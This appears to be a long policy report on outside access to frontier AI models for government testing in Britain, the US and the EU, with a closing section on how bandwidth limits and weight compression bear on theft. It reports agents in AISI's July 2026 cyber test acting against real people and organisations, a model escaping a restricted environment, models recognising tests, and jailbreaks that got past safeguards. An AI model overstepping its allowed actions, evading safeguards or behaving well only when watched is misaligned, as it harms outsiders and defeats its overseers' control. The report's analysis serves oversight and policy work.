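AISI could detect the disguise only because it could read the model's reasoning. It lacked this access to GPT-5 in the earlier round. Souly and colleagues found that GPT-5 never mentioned being tested, while Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned first. But they could see much less of what GPT-5 wrote, so this difference doesn't show that GPT-5 was less likely to suspect a test.

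Even full reasoning text may not show that a model has recognised a test. All the models in the 2026 round could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked, so they might have behaved well because they knew they were being tested. Anthropic had found more signs of test awareness in Mythos's activations than in its written reasoning, but AISI doesn't mention any use of activations in its account.

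The test also covers only one kind of misbehaviour, the sabotage of safety research. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic's documentation describes an earlier version of Mythos escaping a restricted environment and publicising how it did it. A model could do that without sabotaging safety research.

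### Flaws that developers fixed

The clearest benefits have come from AISI's attacks on safeguards. From May to August 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations for the next round of attacks.

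AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. One group of vulnerabilities let harmful material into or out of the product without triggering the moderation system, and OpenAI fixed these by changing the product's configuration. OpenAI also retrained some of its classifiers and used AISI's attacks to measure whether its monitoring had improved.

By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Finding an attack that worked on all kinds of harmful requests now took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. An ordinary attacker would probably be banned before succeeding, but AISI could keep going because OpenAI had turned off the bans.

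After government testers found a way to disguise harmful conversations so that Anthropic's classifiers missed them, the company redesigned its safeguards to deal with that class of attack. Anthropic credits the British and American testers together, so it isn't clear which found the flaw.

These accounts come from companies with an interest in showing that the process works, although they admit to real weaknesses. Even after the fixes, AISI reported in December 2025 that safeguards had improved but that it could still get past those of every system it had tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

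### Why developers take part, and what critics object to

Working with AISI gives developers access to skilled attackers who know things about weapons and intelligence work that a company can't easily learn. Anthropic also runs public programmes that pay people for finding flaws, and it says these bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams can find subtler attacks. OpenAI says outside scrutiny builds trust in its products. A company also gives up relatively little by cooperating, since AISI can't stop it from releasing a model.

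One of the main criticisms is that the developer alone decides whether to release a model. Anthropic chose to release the upgraded Sonnet after both institutes had got past its safeguards. This may have been reasonable, because other models had similar weaknesses. The two institutes said nobody should treat their results as a judgment on whether a model was safe or fit for release. AISI also thinks the science is too young for it to certify models.

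Another complaint is that testers get too little time and too shallow access. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an online commentary on the model's first version from June 2024, suggested that AISI had probably received only the shallowest access, and that users with more time and better techniques might later find dangerous abilities the testers had missed. The joint reports acknowledge much the same problem. AISI's access has since become deeper, at least for testing safeguards, but thorough tests have also become more expensive. In July 2026, AISI warned that low-budget tests could understate what a model can do (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

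Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic object to the British and American institutes using different methods. A single standard would save the companies work and make results easier to compare. But different tests can catch different failures, and a developer could prepare more easily for a fixed set of tests.

The most serious weakness is that access depends on goodwill, including the American government's. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to hold new models back from AISI, and 17 days passed before access resumed. AISI also has to keep the companies' confidence, which became harder after agents in one of its tests acted against real people and organisations in July 2026.

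### Other countries' institutes

By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Many of them work together in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Their joint exercises, however, have mostly used models that were already public.

In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore AISI tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that NDIF also hosts. They used public tests of mathematics, reading and performance in fourteen languages. Two of the tests were probably too easy to distinguish good models, but the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run the same test in different places. A later exercise, which AISI reported in July 2025, tested whether agents leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or create cybersecurity risks.

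Public models suit this purpose because every institute can get them and, if the weights are open, confirm that it has the same model as the other institutes. Institutes can also compare results from tests they ran separately. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, which is consistent with CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2.

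## How Britain lost and regained access in 2026

The US government interrupted foreign access to American models twice in 2026. In June, it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two models. In September, it asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. AISI also had a serious problem in late July, when AI agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations.

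### The June export order

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, on 9 June 2026. The next day, a user of the social network X claimed to have defeated its safety controls. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night.

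The order covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, explains that enforcing a nationality rule on Anthropic's shared cloud service would have been impractical. Some of Anthropic's best-known staff were born outside the United States. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the company would not say whether such employees would also lose access.

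The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers software and technology as well as physical goods. Under the department's rules, showing certain technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. This rule probably explains why the order included foreigners living in America.

Using a model remotely is less obviously an export, because the weights don't move. In 2009, the department advised that renting out computing power over the internet is generally not an export, since the customer receives no software or technology. A rule from January 2025 would have restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

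Stanciuc reports that the June order was, by several accounts, the first export control on specific AI models. It applied even to people who only sent questions and read the answers. So keeping the weights on American servers didn't protect foreigners' access from export controls, though it does make the weights harder to steal. Anthropic would have found the order hard to fight in court, because the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the usual rules for challenging a government agency.

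### Two accounts of the order

Anthropic said the government had not given it specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials knew of a way around the safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from finding weaknesses in software. It said it had received only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and that rival companies' models could find similar minor bugs. Anthropic argued that developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models if the government applied this standard to everyone.

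The administration blamed Anthropic's conduct. A senior official said the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Relations were already poor. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting it on a supply chain blacklist due to take effect later in the year.

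Two days before the order, Anthropic had called for greater federal oversight, including the power to block models with unacceptable risks. But it complained that the government had not acted on fair and fact-based principles.

A nationality rule was poorly suited to the danger Anthropic described, since an American could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreigner. Officials used export law, which is designed to keep things from foreigners, because the executive order President Trump had signed ten days earlier gave them no new power to block a model. The reported terms made no exception for allies.

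The restrictions were temporary. It is unclear whether AISI lost access to Mythos 5. Its British staff were foreign nationals, but Anthropic might have treated a government tester differently from a customer. AISI was running the model by 25 July, so if it lost access on 12 June, the interruption lasted at most 43 days.

### The July incident at AISI

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed this a week later in its *Incident Report* (2026). The agents were supposed to solve a cyber security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted outside the test.

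AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and AISI tested the models under conditions that ordinary customers don't get.

AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm. But in several cases the agents nearly succeeded, and failed only because the people they targeted were vigilant.

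AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse so that it could measure what a capable attacker might achieve. The agents did not break out of the test environment. AISI had considered this setup an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly implied that the challenge had no solution within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

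AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour started, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. Monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran could have caught the problem sooner, but AISI had none.

Structured access offers little protection against this kind of failure. It limits what a tester can take from the developer, but an agent's commands run on the tester's machines. A developer can therefore keep its weights safe while its model does damage through someone else's network. The developers' filters might have blocked some of the July actions, but AISI had permission to turn the filters off.

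### How AISI changed its tests

AISI disabled internal access to the most capable models on the day it discovered the incident. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them:

- **Internet access:** Finer controls limit what agents can reach, and staff have to justify giving an agent internet access instead of allowing it by default.
- **Monitoring:** AISI watches evaluations as they run and can flag or block actions outside their scope.
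- **Test design:** Staff assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that each task has a solution by the intended route.

On 1 October, AISI announced that it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) described this as the first phase of the work.

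AISI had meanwhile found a safer way to study the same behaviour. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports tests of the model from before OpenAI released it. Another AI model simulated the test scenarios from start to finish, so nothing the agent did could reach the outside world, though a simulation may be less realistic.

AISI also plans an independent review by METR, although the two were still discussing its scope in August. METR has the expertise, but AISI is one of METR's funders, so METR is not an ideal judge of AISI's conduct. On 23 October, AISI published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

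### Trusting the tester

The July incident shows that even a well-meaning government institute with skilled security staff can put the public at risk. AISI described its incident as one of several in the industry. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI would respond by reviewing its procedures for outside testing, including requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test.

Stricter conditions could make tests less informative. A real attacker has internet access, so a model tested without it may appear less capable than it is. AISI hopes that finer network controls will keep its tests realistic enough, and says it already used such controls in all its other evaluations.

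Other governments have since published advice on securing test environments. On 16 October, American agencies led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the NSA issued voluntary guidance urging developers to strengthen the isolated environments in which they test models. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject.

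Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November, covers tests like AISI's, in which a model has access to tools or networks or runs with reduced safeguards. It advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its access, to give it only limited permissions and short-lived passwords, and to practise emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards. AISI had not explicitly told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not been clearly necessary with earlier models, but according to the Australian advice, adding that instruction would not have been enough.

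This guidance gives developers no way to check whether a tester follows it. A developer would have to ask for evidence or inspect the tester's systems, and a government may be reluctant to let a foreign company do that. AISI published its own mistakes along with the models' behaviour, and said it was still investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers can use that account to decide what to require before they next turn off their filters for AISI.

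### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The model had relaxed safeguards, and only approved partners in Project Glasswing, the company's cyber security programme, could use it. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit it to AISI, although similar American organisations had received access. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release testing.

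It isn't clear who made the decision. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Kelly and Ruberry, 2026) describes Anthropic as having declined. In its announcement, Anthropic said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. This suggests that Anthropic wanted, or felt it needed, the US government's agreement before sharing the model with Britain.

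The news raised fears in Britain that American developers were becoming "protectionist". Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about it in the House of Commons. Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

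### The White House asks to go first

On 22 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Burnham and Trump met at the United Nations in New York the same day. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had also been helping to manage the American testing centre. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official said the United States should go first "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants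 US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

The security argument has some merit. The first people to use a model that is very good at finding software flaws have an advantage, and the flaws they find take time to fix. But Anthropic had already given Mythos 5.1 to a number of American organisations, and AISI is a government body that had tested the company's earlier models before release. The request was based on testers' nationality, which is a crude guide to how well they would protect a model.

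The official may also have been right that reviewing models first was an established policy. If so, the policy had not previously stopped AISI from testing Anthropic's models before release.

If AISI tested after the US government, it could easily end up not testing before release at all. A developer that gave the US government the full 30 days allowed under Executive Order 14409, and then gave AISI the one to two weeks it needs for its quickest tests, would have to hold back a finished model for 37 to 44 days. A developer in a hurry would probably release the model without waiting for AISI.

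### The request ends

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give their models to AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carries the Reuters account, describes this as a softer stance on international safety work but doesn't give the administration's reason. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, so American policy on AI safety was changing more widely.

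Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before access returned, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The disruption was longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released without AISI's involvement 40 days before the reversal.

AISI responded to these events cautiously. On 12 October, it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), in which it described the American testing centre as a partner and offered to help the industry develop standards. AISI wrote that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers. It relied on their cooperation, so it had good reason to avoid a confrontation.

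### Which models AISI has received

The public record of AISI's access is much clearer for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's.

| Model | Released in 2026 | What is publicly known about AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | June | In use by 25 July, with cyber filters off |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September, to American organisations | Withheld before release; later access unclear |
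| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September | Reportedly withheld before release; later access unclear |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September | Reportedly covered by the White House's request; later access unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | By 28 September | Tested before release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | Tested with cyber safeguards off; results published on 1 December |

The entry for Opus 5.5 is based on Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), which describes it as the second model that Anthropic had declined to submit within a month.

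AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra four days after Politico's story. OpenAI may have shared the model before the White House made its request, or the request may not have covered it.

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra on a new simulated company network, which AISI had designed without planting any weaknesses. OpenAI's customers can't turn off the cyber safeguards, so AISI must have regained special access to OpenAI's models by then. It may not have had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release, because the results came out about two weeks afterwards.

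On 29 November, AISI's directors wrote to Burnham about the growing use of AI to develop new AI models. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) drew on AISI's own tests and on companies' internal data, according to a German blog's summary (ai-monitor, *#waskannschonpassieren*, 2026). The summary doesn't list the models AISI had received. The companies' figures don't prove that AISI had special access to their data, because at least one figure, METR's estimate that models were improving about twice as fast as before, also appeared in a published report.

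That report on Anthropic also led to a dispute over access. A House of Commons committee asked the company why it had redacted parts of METR's findings. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster (White, 2026). Anthropic accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but it refused to show the committee the information, which METR, an American non-profit, had already seen.

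The letter adds that Anthropic values its work with AISI and looks forward to continuing it. It doesn't mention Mythos 5.1 or any later model.

### Access that depends on Washington

The September request was much less dramatic than the June order, but it may be the more worrying precedent for Britain, because a developer has a strong commercial reason to defend its customers' access but not AISI's. In June, Anthropic lost the use of a product that it said hundreds of millions of people had, and it protested publicly within hours. In September, the companies could keep selling their models and only a foreign tester lost access. Neither company publicly objected.

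The White House also didn't need to show it had the legal power to stop the companies from sharing models. Anthropic would have found even a polite request hard to refuse, because it had seen in June what the government could do to its products and was still in a dispute over the blacklist.

Britain had no legal way to insist on access, and its 2024 agreement with the United States on joint testing did not prevent the request. Parliament could require companies to submit their models before selling them in Britain. Such a law would give developers a stronger reason to cooperate with AISI, but it wouldn't let them ignore an American export order. It also might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations.

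Britain has something to offer in return for access. AISI's attacks have helped OpenAI and Anthropic fix weaknesses in their safeguards, which also protects Americans, and US evaluators use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Washington would lose some of that benefit if it shut AISI out for long. But this influence works slowly, and a model can go from its first outside tests to public release within weeks.

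AISI's access to leading Chinese models is in one respect more secure than its access to American ones, because the Chinese models' weights are open and neither government can withdraw copies already in Britain. But the Chinese models trail the leading closed ones, so testing them can't replace early access to the most capable models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted and should develop other strengths. They suggest helping British companies that test AI systems and doing more research on ways to verify claims about AI. They also think Britain could act as an honest broker because it is not one of the two AI superpowers. That work could make AISI valuable to other countries even when the US government withholds a model, but the British government would still have to rely on the developer or on American officials to learn what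 that model could do.

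## European law: access as a condition of selling in the market

European Union law requires any company that offers a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) in the EU to let the European Commission, the EU's executive, test it on request. This applies to American and Chinese companies as well as European ones. Britain, by contrast, can test an American model only if the developer agrees.

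The power comes from the AI Act of 2024. The Act's strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

### What the Commission can demand

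Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, evaluate a model to check whether its developer is obeying the Act, but only if the documents the Office has already requested are insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. Before either kind of evaluation, it consults a board of representatives from the member states. Its request for access has to give the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines.

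The article mentions access through APIs or other technical means, "including source code". The Digital Omnibus, a set of 2026 amendments, changed other parts of the Act but not this wording, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*, an online text updated to 27 July.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed rules, goes much further. It lets the Commission ask for access to the weights and the servers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. That is deeper access than the British or American testing centres are publicly known to have received from a closed model's developer.

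The regulation doesn't specify whether "access to model weights" means examining them on the developer's machines or taking a copy. Officials would find it hard to justify demanding a copy, because the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation and they could do most tests without one.

The Commission can also order a developer to switch off any logging that would record the evaluation. This addresses the risk that the developer will keep the secret test questions. A dishonest developer could leave a hidden log running, though inspectors with access to the servers might find it. Developers that comply can't monitor the session for misuse, so they have to trust the evaluators.

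### Who does the testing

The AI Office can do the work itself or appoint independent experts. It can choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, invite applications or hire a contractor. The developer may object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months, and whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before. Neither automatically disqualifies the expert. Considering them is a sensible precaution, but it counts against the people with the most practice. METR, for example, has worked under confidentiality agreements with OpenAI and has a contract with the AI Office.

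The office needs outside help. The unit responsible for these powers had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). AISI is much larger and has no enforcement duties.

### What a refusal costs

The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

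Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, points out that blocking an evaluation is an offence in itself, so a company can be fined even if its model isn't dangerous. A developer also can't hide an outright refusal, as it might hide a leak or a secret log.

The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. In an emergency, if the Commission finds initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, it can keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

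Losing the market could cost far more than a fine. If the company with €20 billion in sales earned a fifth of that in Europe, leaving would cost it €4 billion a year in revenue. It would presumably give evaluators a good deal of access to avoid that.

### The Code of Practice

Most outside testing in Europe is supposed to happen without an order from the Commission. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show that it does in another way.

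Before releasing a model with systemic risk, signatories to the Code should have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test it. A signatory can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched early enough and couldn't find anyone qualified. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days.

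Under the Code, evaluation teams should get the access their tests require, which may include activations, gradients and a version of the model with few safeguards. It suggests that 20 business days is adequate for most tests. After release, signatories should give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

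The Code also addresses several problems evaluators have had under private contracts. Companies may not train on an evaluator's questions without permission. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. These protections are close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but they cover only the evaluators a company admits.

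Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these promises. Meta refused, arguing that the rules held back innovation, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

It is hard to check how well the signatories have kept their promises. They must send the AI Office a report on each model that includes any outside evaluations or explains why there were none, but the public gets a summary at most. Evaluators' own accounts are mixed. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was much as the Code describes. But Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months after it agreed to sign, and evaluators had a week with the model, well short of 20 business days.

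OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about an incident in May 2026, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required the company to report it.

The company also chooses the evaluators and makes many of the judgments that determine the result. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access alone won't show regulators why a developer considered a test conclusive or decided to stop testing. Martino Lena wants a public list of such decisions so that regulators can compare companies. The list would help most where the AI Office relies on a company's documents, as it has done so far.

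### The first four months

Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission began by sending information requests in August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests covered, among other subjects, how the companies let outsiders test their models.

The AI Office then turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations during tests that summer. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cited a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January.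 The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

As far as is publicly known, the AI Office has not yet used Article 92 to test an American or Chinese model. If the companies' answers about the hacking incidents are inadequate, it will have legal grounds to do so. It wouldn't need Article 92 to test the main Chinese models, because it could download the weights as CAISI did.

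The office may also want a more permanent presence. It has asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations", according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

### Five months to get Mythos

Another EU body has tested American models by agreement. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wanted access to Mythos after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026.

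In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to demand access for ENISA. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the model with the Parliament, citing short notice. By contrast, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model of its own, IAPP reported.

Anthropic agreed around the start of June to admit ENISA to Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on how to keep the model secure. The American export order came less than two weeks later and probably made the talks harder.

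On 10 September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). Approved partners had been using that model since June. Techzine reported that ENISA did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra much sooner, within about a week of its release on 3 September.

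So ENISA did not get early access to Mythos in the sense that AISI did. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA is testing, so the safeguards may or may not be on.

The AI Act may have helped behind the scenes. Pisonero Hernández reported that, before the enforcement powers began, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had pointed out that access would become mandatory where necessary from August. But Anthropic had agreed in principle two months before that date, and the Commission credited "constructive engagement". Nobody has shown that the threat of a fine led Anthropic to agree.

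### The researchers' route under the Digital Services Act

Article 92 gives ordinary academics no way to apply for access. Another European law, the Digital Services Act, gives them one for social media and other large online services. Its Article 40 imposes the kind of legal duty that Beers and Toner wanted after the Christchurch Call pilot. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. LinkedIn, which joined the pilot voluntarily, now has to answer access requests under Article 40.

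A researcher applies to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the company has its European headquarters. For many of the largest American companies, that is Ireland's media regulator. Researchers can also apply through the regulator in their own country, which gives an opinion, but the company's home regulator decides.

The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses who is funding the research and can keep the data safe. The study must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and the researcher must publish the results free of charge. If the application passes, the regulator orders the company to provide the data.

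The regulator also decides how the researcher will get the data. A download may be enough for less sensitive material, but the regulator can require a secure processing environment for more sensitive material, where the researcher analyses the data without taking it away. The rules' examples of available data include the results of companies' own experiments with new features. Knott and colleagues wanted these experimental comparisons, which the Christchurch Call pilot's fixed logs could not provide.

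A company has 15 days to ask for changes to a data request. It can object that it doesn't have the data, or that providing it would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the request. The regulator then has 15 days to decide, so a trade secret objection doesn't block access by itself.

Applications opened on 29 October 2025. A regulator has 80 working days to decide, so some of the first applicants may have waited until late February 2026. There is therefore little evidence of how often researchers get what they ask for.

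Companies have reason to take the duty seriously. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which a separate rule in Article 40 covers.

The same procedure could work for AI models. A regulator could vet the researchers and settle disputes over trade secrets, and the developer could host the secure environment. It would be harder to decide which results researchers may take away without exposing the weights.

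### Where the leverage runs out

The AI Act gives the EU power over products, but how far that power extends to unreleased models is disputed. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the Commission maintains that the duties for the most advanced models begin with the main training run and last until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted by Soares, sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing.

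The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. That might help the Commission with the summer's hacking incidents, but the companies could say they meant to test their agents in isolation. Until a court decides, the EU can count on being able to test a model only after it goes on sale in Europe. Britain has often tested models earlier by agreement.

A developer can also choose not to sell a model in Europe, and then threatening to close the European market does little. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, which seems to put it beyond Article 92. The Act also generally leaves out models that a company uses only for internal work, and those may be its most capable ones.

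Outsiders can easily access open-weight models, but the law is hard to enforce against their developers. The power to recall a model is of little use once people have downloaded it, and a Chinese developer with few sales or assets in Europe may not fear a fine.

The hardest case is when a foreign government forbids the company to comply. If the US government prohibited Anthropic from giving the AI Office access to a model, the Commission could fine the company or ban the model, but people who wilfully broke the prohibition could face up to 20 years in prison under American export law. Anthropic would almost certainly obey the US government, and the EU would still be unable to test the model.

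European pressure would be useless if the American order also stopped sales to Europeans, as the June order did, because there would be no European revenue left to threaten. It might work better against a narrower restriction, like the White House's September request to keep new models from AISI. An American company that could lose billions in European sales because of such a request would have good reason to lobby Washington to drop it.

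The US government can also apply pressure. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. The Commission would have to decide whether testing one model was worth a trade dispute, and European businesses that relied on the model would probably oppose a ban too.

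## What each side can take or check through a controlled interface

Whether outsiders get access by contract, goodwill or European law, the weight holder needs to know what could leak through the interface, and the outsider needs to know which model is answering.

### What a daily limit can stop

A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up 1 TB. If an interface let out at most 10 MB of results a day, sending that much data through it would take 100,000 days, or about 274 years. The limit holds whatever method an attacker uses. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. In 2025, Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights.

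However, a thief can compress the weights first. Companies need a compressed model to run efficiently, but a thief only needs to restore it later. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then repaired the damage with further training. Its accuracy on the MMLU exam fell by only 1.6%. They think 0.1 bits per weight might be enough for a model with 70 billion weights. They based that estimate on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, which is weaker evidence than a test of the restored model.

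The table applies these figures to the 10 MB limit and to the 2.2 GB limit, under which downloading Llama 3.1 405B from NDIF would take a year.

| Model and daily limit | Uncompressed | At 1.15 bits per weight | At 0.1 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion one-byte weights, 10 MB | 100,000 days | 14,400 days | 1,250 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2.2 GB | 368 days | 26 days | 2 days |

The stricter limit still gives years of protection, long enough for the model to become old, while the looser one might give only a few weeks, or even days.

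Strict limits are practical only if honest users need far less data than the weights contain, and people who study activations can easily need more. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each of which produces 16,384 activations for every token. At two bytes each, that comes to

126 × 16,384 × 2 = 4,128,768 bytes, or about 4.1 MB per token.

A million tokens therefore yield about 4.1 TB of activations, five times the size of the model's 810 GB of weights. Under the 10 MB limit, a researcher could download the activations for two tokens a day. If the operator raised the limit to allow a million tokens a day, a thief could take the uncompressed weights in under five hours. The operator could then no longer rule out theft by the volume of data leaving, even though the activations themselves don't necessarily reveal the weights.

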